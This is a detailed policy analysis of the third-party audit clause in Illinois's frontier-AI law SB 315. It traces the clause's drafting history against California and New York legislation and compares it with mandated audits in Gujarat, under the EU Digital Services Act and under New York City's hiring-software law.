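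Illinois and California both provide an anonymous internal channel for employees, with monthly updates to the person who raised the concern and quarterly reports to directors. Davis Wright Tremaine wrongly lists this channel as one of two other ways in which Illinois goes further than California. New York's law has no whistleblower rules. The firm is right about the other difference, that a federal standard can replace the Illinois rules only if it requires audits. But such a standard could replace much more of the Illinois law, including the audit, whereas California and New York let a federal standard replace only their incident-reporting rules.

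Illinois added a small requirement that large developers publish the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This could help auditors use software to compare a year's summaries with the company's internal test results.

### The audits that California dropped

California came close to requiring audits in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2026. The auditor would have reported any noncompliance, the developer would have published a redacted version of the report, and the Attorney General could have requested the full one. The bill would also have required a state agency to write binding rules for the auditors, which Illinois has not done.

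The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued mainly that the bill singled out models for their size and cost and ignored whether people used them in high-risk settings, not that it required an audit.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. According to the California State Assembly, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out their recommendations and was "much narrower than its predecessor". A July 2025 version still included a yearly audit, but only starting in 2030. The Assembly rewrote the bill on 5 September. The California Legislature's (2025) summary of the rewritten bill lists safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but no audit.

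SB 53's findings do not explain why the bill omitted audits. Technology companies had long complained that mandatory audits were too burdensome, so the sponsors may have dropped a requirement that was still years from taking effect to protect the rest of the bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after the rewrite. Scott Wisor's Secure AI Project, one of the bill's three sponsoring groups, had therefore seen an audit clause fail before it tried again in Illinois.

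### When New York lost its audit

Accounts of what happened in New York differ. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights writes that the state "initially passed" an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, and that the provision was "quietly stripped" after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. This suggests that the legislature passed the requirement and that it was removed while Hochul was deciding whether to sign the bill.

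New York's audit requirement more likely disappeared before the vote. The bill introduced in March 2025 required a yearly outside audit. But MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, which describes the version that passed that June, mentions only duties to write, publish and follow safety documents, to report incidents within 72 hours, and not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The summary may have left the audit out, but that would be odd, because an annual audit would have been one of the most expensive duties in the bill.

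Hochul's published reason for wanting changes concerns the bill as a whole, so it doesn't settle the matter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum as saying the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her solution was to align New York's law with California's. California had no audit requirement by then, so this would have removed New York's if it had still been in the bill.

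The negotiations removed the law's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Illinois legislators dropped a similar ban when they moved from HB 4705 to SB 315, so all three states ended up requiring developers to follow rules they wrote themselves, without setting a minimum level of safety.

### The Illinois drafts

Didech proposed audits in two bills before SB 315. The version of the first that he filed in March 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), covered companies based on their spending. A company qualified if it had developed a model using at least $5 million worth of computing power and had used at least $100 million worth on such models in the previous 12 months. The bill's duties applied to all the company's general-purpose models except those its safety protocol excluded as low-risk. This would have addressed much of the problem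 of capable models below 10^26 operations, because ten efficient models costing $10 million each would together have reached the $100 million threshold.

HB 3506 was tougher than the final Act in other ways. It would have required developers to publish a transparency report every 90 days and keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It would also have let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a company whose activities posed an imminent threat of catastrophic harm.

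Didech's 2026 bill, HB 4705, adopted California's threshold of 10^26 operations and added rules on chatbots and children. It kept the audit but dropped the duty to publish the report. Its incident-reporting rules were stricter than the final Act's in one respect, because they would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt.

SB 315 had been in the Senate since January 2025 as a placeholder with no AI content. On 11 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which replaced the whole text. The amendment's audit clause follows California's vetoed SB 1047 almost word for word. The Act still contains that bill's phrase "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", so Illinois auditors will assess something that California legislators first asked for in 2024.

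Eight days later, on 19 May, Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which contains the audit clause that became law.

| | HB 3506 (2025) | HB 4705 (2026) | SB 315, 11 May | SB 315, 19 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit begins | No separate date | 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Who may audit | A "reputable" auditor with compliance and AI safety experts | Same | An "independent" third party | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, or the reverse |
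| What the auditor reports | Any noncompliance, unclear promises, and possible false statements or improper redactions | Same | "Any identified instances of noncompliance" | "Material deviations" |
| Publication | Within 90 days | Not required | Required, with no deadline | Within 30 days |
| What the Attorney General can see | The full report | The full report | The report, with only the redactions that federal law requires | The report, with the developer's ordinary redactions |

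### What improved between 11 and 19 May

The new rules on auditors were the biggest improvement. Under the 11 May text, the auditor had to be "independent" and follow "best practices", but nothing else limited the developer's choice. A developer could have hired a firm in which it owned a 20% stake and argued that the firm still worked independently. It could also have promised the auditor a bonus for a clean report. The 19 May text bans both arrangements, requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, and makes them follow generally accepted auditing standards.

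The report will also be easier for readers to judge. The auditor must now describe its method and the information it reviewed, name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, none of which the earlier text required. The public should be able to tell, for example, if an auditor only read policies and never looked at logs.

The publication deadline is also a clear improvement. Without one, a developer that received a damaging report in June could have waited until after a share sale in November to publish it, and the Attorney General would have had to argue over how long a delay was acceptable. The high-level summary, also new on 19 May, will help readers who don't have time for a long report.

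The later start date means a year with no audit, during which AI developers may release several generations of models. But the 11 May version would have required developers to start hiring auditors less than six months after Pritzker signed the bill, before anyone had written a standard for the work. The framework duty would have begun only when the Act took effect, so those first auditors would also have had little to check under Illinois law. The extra year seems justified for the audit, but less clearly for the framework, since the big developers already had to publish one in California.

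### What got worse

The most damaging change was to the state's access to the audit report. Every earlier Illinois version would have let the Attorney General read all or nearly all of it. For example, if a developer redacted the auditor's sentence about a weakness in its computer security, the Attorney General could have requested the report under the 11 May text and read the sentence, unless a federal law required the redaction. Under the final Act, the developer can argue that it may withhold the sentence from the state as well as the public.

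Developers fairly objected that the 11 May version did not clearly exempt audit reports from freedom-of-information requests, so a journalist or competitor might have obtained a nearly complete report from the state. The 19 May text fixed this by exempting unredacted reports and the auditor's working papers, which left little reason to also cut back what the state could see. Legislators could restore the 11 May wording on access and keep the exemption.

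Replacing "any identified instances of noncompliance" with "material deviations" also weakened the audit, though less seriously. Suppose an auditor reads 300 access requests and finds 12 that a manager approved a day late. The 11 May text would have required the auditor to report all 12. The Act lets the auditor leave them out if they seem unimportant. This shortens the report, and a long list of trivial lapses might have hidden the serious ones. But it also lets a lenient auditor call a serious lapse immaterial, and readers won't know what the auditor left out. The legislature could have required the report to put material deviations at the front and a full list in an appendix.

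The 11 May text also required a "detailed assessment" of the developer's steps to comply, while the Act requires only a "description" of whether the developer substantially complied. Unlike the earlier text, the Act lets developers restrict how auditors take notes and copy documents. But it also gives auditors a firmer right to see "all materials reasonably necessary", so their overall access is probably about the same.

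Another change allowed developers to replace the state audit by following a federal standard. In the 11 May version, they could follow a federal standard instead of the state's rules only for incident reporting, as in California and New York. The 19 May version extended this option to the whole Act, provided that the federal standard requires audits.

On balance, the 19 May version is better for the public but worse for the state. An audit by a firm with a stake in the result would have been worth very little, even if the Attorney General could read all of it. The legislative record shows who filed each amendment but not who asked for the changes, so it isn't clear which changes the developers wanted.

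### The votes

The bill moved quickly once it had its new text. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the Senate's Executive Committee approved the first amendment 13 to 0 on 13 May and the second 13 to 0 on 20 May. Edly-Allen filed two more amendments on 20 and 21 May, neither of which changed the audit clause. One of them must have removed two sentences on companies that modify someone else's model, because those sentences are in the 19 May text but not in the Act. The removed sentences would have confirmed that such a company counts as a frontier developer only if it meets the definition for its own modified version.

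The Senate adopted all four amendments on 21 May and passed the bill 52 to 5 the same day. A House committee approved it 12 to 0 on 26 May, and the full House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. Didech then filed a motion to reconsider the vote and withdrew it two days later, so the bill formally cleared both houses on 29 May. The final audit clause had been public for only eight days when the House voted, which may help explain some of its loose drafting.

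The bill had support from both parties, and the Republican leaders in the two chambers, Senator John Curran and Representative Tony McCombie, co-sponsored it. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that SB 315 was part of a package of eight bills, and that lawmakers wanted a "de facto" national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". Most of SB 315 served that aim by copying laws that developers already had to follow. This probably made the bill easier to pass, because it added only one large new requirement.

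According to the Daily Herald, Didech compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel at the signing, and said governments had responded to each by building safeguards rather than banning it or leaving it alone.

### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, although it would make them pay for the audits. In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane praised the legislature's "real bipartisan leadership" and said that "clear expectations around safety, transparency, incident reporting, and accountability matter". His statement did not mention audits. Anthropic says it was the first AI laboratory to support SB 315.

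OpenAI had a strategic reason to support the bill. It wants states to pass matching laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState. An audit that only one state requires doesn't fit that plan perfectly, but the cost is small for a company of OpenAI's size, and opposing the bill might have encouraged Illinois to write a law less like California's and New York's.

Several trade groups, including NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed the bill or criticised its audit requirement, mainly because auditors had no agreed standards to follow. The NYU Stern Center describes this as a fierce lobbying effort by the technology industry that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies would have to comply with the bill and were asking legislators to pass it, which must have weakened the claim that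 nobody could comply.

### The bill to limit liability

OpenAI's record in Illinois is more mixed than its statement on SB 315 suggests. It earlier supported another bill there, which the news aggregator Feedbagel identifies as SB 3444. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", in which a frontier model causes or materially enables the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through certain weapons or through criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention.

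To get this protection, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. It would have lost the protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. If a model had helped someone make a nerve agent that killed 300 people, and the developer had tested the model carelessly but followed its published protocol, the victims' families could not have held the developer liable. Under SB 315, they keep whatever claims existing law gives them.

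SB 3444 did not require an audit, so families who doubted that a developer had followed its protocol would have had to prove that it had not, using the company's own records. The bill also required only a "high-level summary" of subjects such as testing and safeguards. A developer could have skipped both the protocol and the report if it did not reasonably foresee that its new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

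Lehane has since said that OpenAI's blanket support for the bill was an oversight and that the company never supported the liability shield. This is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 3444, which had almost nothing to support apart from the shield. Developers would have had to publish a protocol and a report only if they wanted the shield.

### Audits in other states

A Michigan bill from June 2025, HB 4668, would also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. It resembles Didech's HB 3506 more than the final Illinois Act, so if it passes, a developer covered by both states' laws might need to give its auditor two different sets of questions.

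New York may be able to move towards audits by building on its existing law. Davis Wright Tremaine says the amended RAISE Act gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, and the department already requires the largest financial companies it regulates to have independent cybersecurity audits. It is unclear whether its power over AI developers extends to a requirement as large as an annual audit, especially since legislators removed one from the bill. The department's AI office must also report every year from January 2028 and can recommend changes to the law. Its first report is due just as the Illinois audit requirement begins, so it can't make recommendations based on actual Illinois audits until at least 2029.

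## What other compulsory audits have achieved

The Illinois audit has no results yet, but three earlier audit requirements do. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a randomised experiment found that pollution auditors reported far more honestly under a system in which factories no longer chose and paid them. The closest match to the Illinois requirement is in the European Union, where private firms have audited the largest online platforms every year since 2024. In New York City, so few employers published the required audits of their hiring software that nobody could tell how many were breaking the law.

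### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the readings were accurate and whether a different system would improve them.

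Gujarat's rules for auditors were stricter than Illinois's will be. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years and could decertify it for false reports. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories chose their auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500), well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples. Some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

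The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit;
- staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
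- in the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, where 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put a factory within the legal limit, often only just within it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. In a summary of the research, Duflo and colleagues write that auditors under the old system reported 7% of factories exceeding the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%.

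In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. So the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Average emissions from factories under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest factories cut back. Those factories risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

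The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the factories got them all together. Some evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce each other. Occasional re-checks do little to deter an auditor who still needs a reputation for leniency to win work, and a higher fee alone would not stop a factory from bribing its auditor.

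Illinois has none of the four changes. Its developers choose and pay their auditors, and nobody routinely repeats the auditors' tests or rewards accuracy. Illinois also lacks the certification and three-year limit of Gujarat's old system, which failed even with them. The Act does ban fees that depend on the findings.

The danger is probably smaller in Illinois than in Gujarat, though. A developer may well pay $1 million or more for an audit, so the auditor can afford to do the work. A large accounting firm would also lose far more than a small local firm if one of its reports were exposed as false. Developers must publish the reports, so journalists and researchers can look for mistakes, but they can't recheck the company's access logs themselves.

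Re-checking would be the easiest change for Illinois to copy. With five developers, a 20% rate would mean choosing one developer at random each year and having a second auditor repeat part of its audit. The legislature would first have to give someone the power to order this. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few organisations are both qualified and free of ties to the developers.

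### Online platforms in the European Union

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company meets duties such as handling complaints, explaining why it removed a post, and assessing "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to children.

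The platform chooses and pays its auditor, as developers do in Illinois, but the independence rules are stricter. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) says that the auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, and that the two may not work together for more than ten years in a row.

The auditor gives a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion, and must recommend fixes for anything less than positive. If the auditor could not audit something, it must explain why, according to the text of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Platforms then publish a report on how they responded to the recommendations.

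EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits (Albert 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*). Only Wikipedia, which hired the smaller firm Holistic AI, got a clean report. Large accounting firms were therefore willing to criticise technology companies that paid them, which is encouraging for Illinois.

The second round, published in late 2025, was more favourable. The table uses figures from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

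| Duty | Negative opinions, 2024 | Negative opinions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All duties | 11% | 6% |
| Explaining why the platform restricted a post | 26% | 5% |
| Avoiding manipulative design | About 26% | 5% |
| Transparency and user choice in recommendation algorithms | 13–25% | 0% |
| Promptly telling people what happened to content they reported | 15% | 43% |

Platforms made some real changes. For example, more of them now disclose the main factors in their recommendation algorithms, and several stopped showing advertisements to minors. It is hard to know how much the audits contributed, since the platforms also faced investigations and possible fines. KPMG, itself a DSA auditor, found limited evidence that platforms' quick fixes to their systems for reporting illegal content would last.

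The opinions also depend heavily on how strict the auditor is. Wikipedia kept the same auditor but went from a clean report in the first round to 23% negative opinions in the second, the highest share that round. Part of the increase comes from KPMG's method of counting, which applied one opinion on a whole article of the law to every duty in that article. But Wikipedia's compliance is unlikely to have worsened so much in a year, so its first audit was probably too lenient.

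Overall verdicts were nearly useless for comparing companies. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) reports that 19 of the 23 services in the second round of audits received a negative overall verdict, although 79% of the opinions on individual duties were positive.

#### When auditors declined to conclude

In the first round, auditors gave no verdict on 110 of the 1,305 applicable items in Zornetta's table, or about 8%. They lacked evidence for 57 of these and withheld a verdict on the other 53 because the European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, was already investigating. In the second round, KPMG found that auditors reached no conclusion in 17–18% of cases on the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

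The European Contact Group, a coalition of accounting firms, had advised auditors to withhold many of these opinions, reasoning that the Commission might have important evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert thinks auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no basis for this practice in Article 37. He points out that EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook while stating that the company had cooperated fully.

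Giving no verdict on matters under investigation leaves the most important issues out of an audit. The first auditor of AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, found no outright violations but gave no verdict on 19 items under investigation. The European Commission later fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods.

The social network X's auditor, FTI Consulting, by contrast, gave opinions despite the Commission's investigation. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms and advertising affected systemic risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation, and replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. But FTI also found that X gave researchers proper access to public data, which contradicted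 the Commission's preliminary findings.

Illinois developers could switch auditors in the same way. One of them, xAI, became X's sister company when it bought X in 2025. The Act does not excuse an auditor from reporting on a duty that the Attorney General is investigating, but unlike EU law, it doesn't expressly require an explanation for each gap.

#### How deeply the auditors looked

Holznagel's main complaint is that auditors avoided interpreting the law. EY agreed with Facebook's owner, Meta, that it would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and it often used the company's own definitions. For example, the law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block, and Holznagel found no sign that EY questioned this.

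An Illinois auditor will have to accept many of the definitions in a developer's framework. But the Act itself sets some standards, such as the rule that redactions must be "necessary", and an auditor checking compliance with the Act cannot let the developer define that word.

Auditors also did little technical testing. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found inconsistent methods and a lack of technical depth. It recommends using simulated users to observe what an algorithm does, and cites research that examined TikTok's explanations for its recommendations this way. For 34% of the videos shown to test accounts, TikTok said the account was seeing the video because it had "commented on similar videos", although the accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who only read TikTok's description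 of its system would have missed this. An Illinois auditor who only read a developer's documents could similarly fail to notice that a safeguard described in them doesn't work.

#### The 2026 reports and the regulator

The third round was still coming out in early December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. Only a regulator can make a company act on an auditor's finding, even if the auditor repeats it every year.

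The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, while the maximum in Illinois is $3 million per violation. Under the EU's audit rules, published on EUR-Lex, audits are only "one among several sources of information" for the Commission.

The Commission can also tell companies and auditors what it expects. It published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and most platforms now compare their practices with them. The rule required only "appropriate and proportionate measures", so the guidelines gave auditors more specific standards to test against. Guidance from the Illinois Agency could do the same for vague parts of the Act.

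European auditing practices may carry over directly to Illinois. EY audits both Google's and Meta's platforms under the DSA, and both companies will probably need an Illinois audit. OpenAI will also be audited under the DSA, because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

### Hiring software in New York City

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required annual independent audits of certain software that employers use to help choose whom to hire or promote. The auditor must check the software for racial and gender bias, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

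For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the bias audits of hiring software required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 audits. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions, and employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit might use no such software, might have decided that its managers make the real decisions, or might be ignoring the law. Job applicants cannot tell which, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

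This discretion may also have distorted the published results. Nearly all the audits the students found passed a common rule-of-thumb test for discrimination. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

New York City did little to find violations of its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city handled complaints inconsistently and seldom looked for violations itself. Complaints were a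 poor way to find violations because applicants often don't know that software has screened them. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Illinois should mostly avoid this problem when identifying companies. An employer can use hiring software without outsiders noticing, but a company that trains frontier models usually sells them to millions of people. If one of the five likely developers were missing from the Agency's public list of filers, journalists would quickly ask why. But the absence of a little-known company near the threshold would be as ambiguous as a missing audit in New York.

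The same problem could easily return for individual models, because the list names only companies. If a developer releases a model without the required transparency report, outsiders can't tell whether the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations or the developer has broken the law. The auditor can find out from the training records. A good audit report would therefore list every model the developer released that year and state which ones the auditor treated as frontier models.

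The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a missing report in March 2029 could likewise mean either that the developer never hired an auditor or that the auditor is still working.

### Signs of a weak audit

Readers of the first Illinois reports will have no earlier ones to compare them with, but these three cases suggest what to look for. Each sign in the table can have an innocent explanation.

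| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer gets a clean report in nearly identical words | The auditors use a standard template, and the developers complied | Whether each report describes tests that the developer could have failed |
| Many results only just meet the requirement | Staff work to deadlines | Whether the auditor checked the original records |
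| The report gives no finding on some duties | The duty did not arise that year | Whether the auditor explains the gap |
| The auditor uses the developer's definition of a term in the Act | The definition is reasonable | Whether the auditor explains why it accepted the definition |
| The developer redacts much of the method or the findings | The passages would help an attacker | Whether the reasons fit what is missing, and whether other developers published similar details |
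| A small team finished in a few weeks | The framework contains few promises | How many records the team read and how many people it interviewed |
| The developer replaces its auditor after a critical report | The auditor had no staff available or had developed a conflict of interest | Whether the new auditor follows up the old findings |

Clean reports deserve particular suspicion in the first year. Only one of the first 19 DSA audits was clean, even though many of the companies were large and had plenty of lawyers. If all five Illinois developers received clean reports, they might have prepared unusually well, but more likely their frameworks promised little or the auditors were not thorough.

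A long list of deviations doesn't prove that an audit was thorough, either. An auditor could report thirty forms that were filed late and never test whether the controls on access to model weights work.

The best evidence of how well an auditor did its work will often come later. If an employee, a journalist or the Attorney General shows that a developer violated its framework during a year when the auditor found no deviations, readers can check the report to see what the auditor examined. A single theft is easy to miss when sampling an access log, but an auditor who never asked for the log would have a much weaker excuse for missing it.
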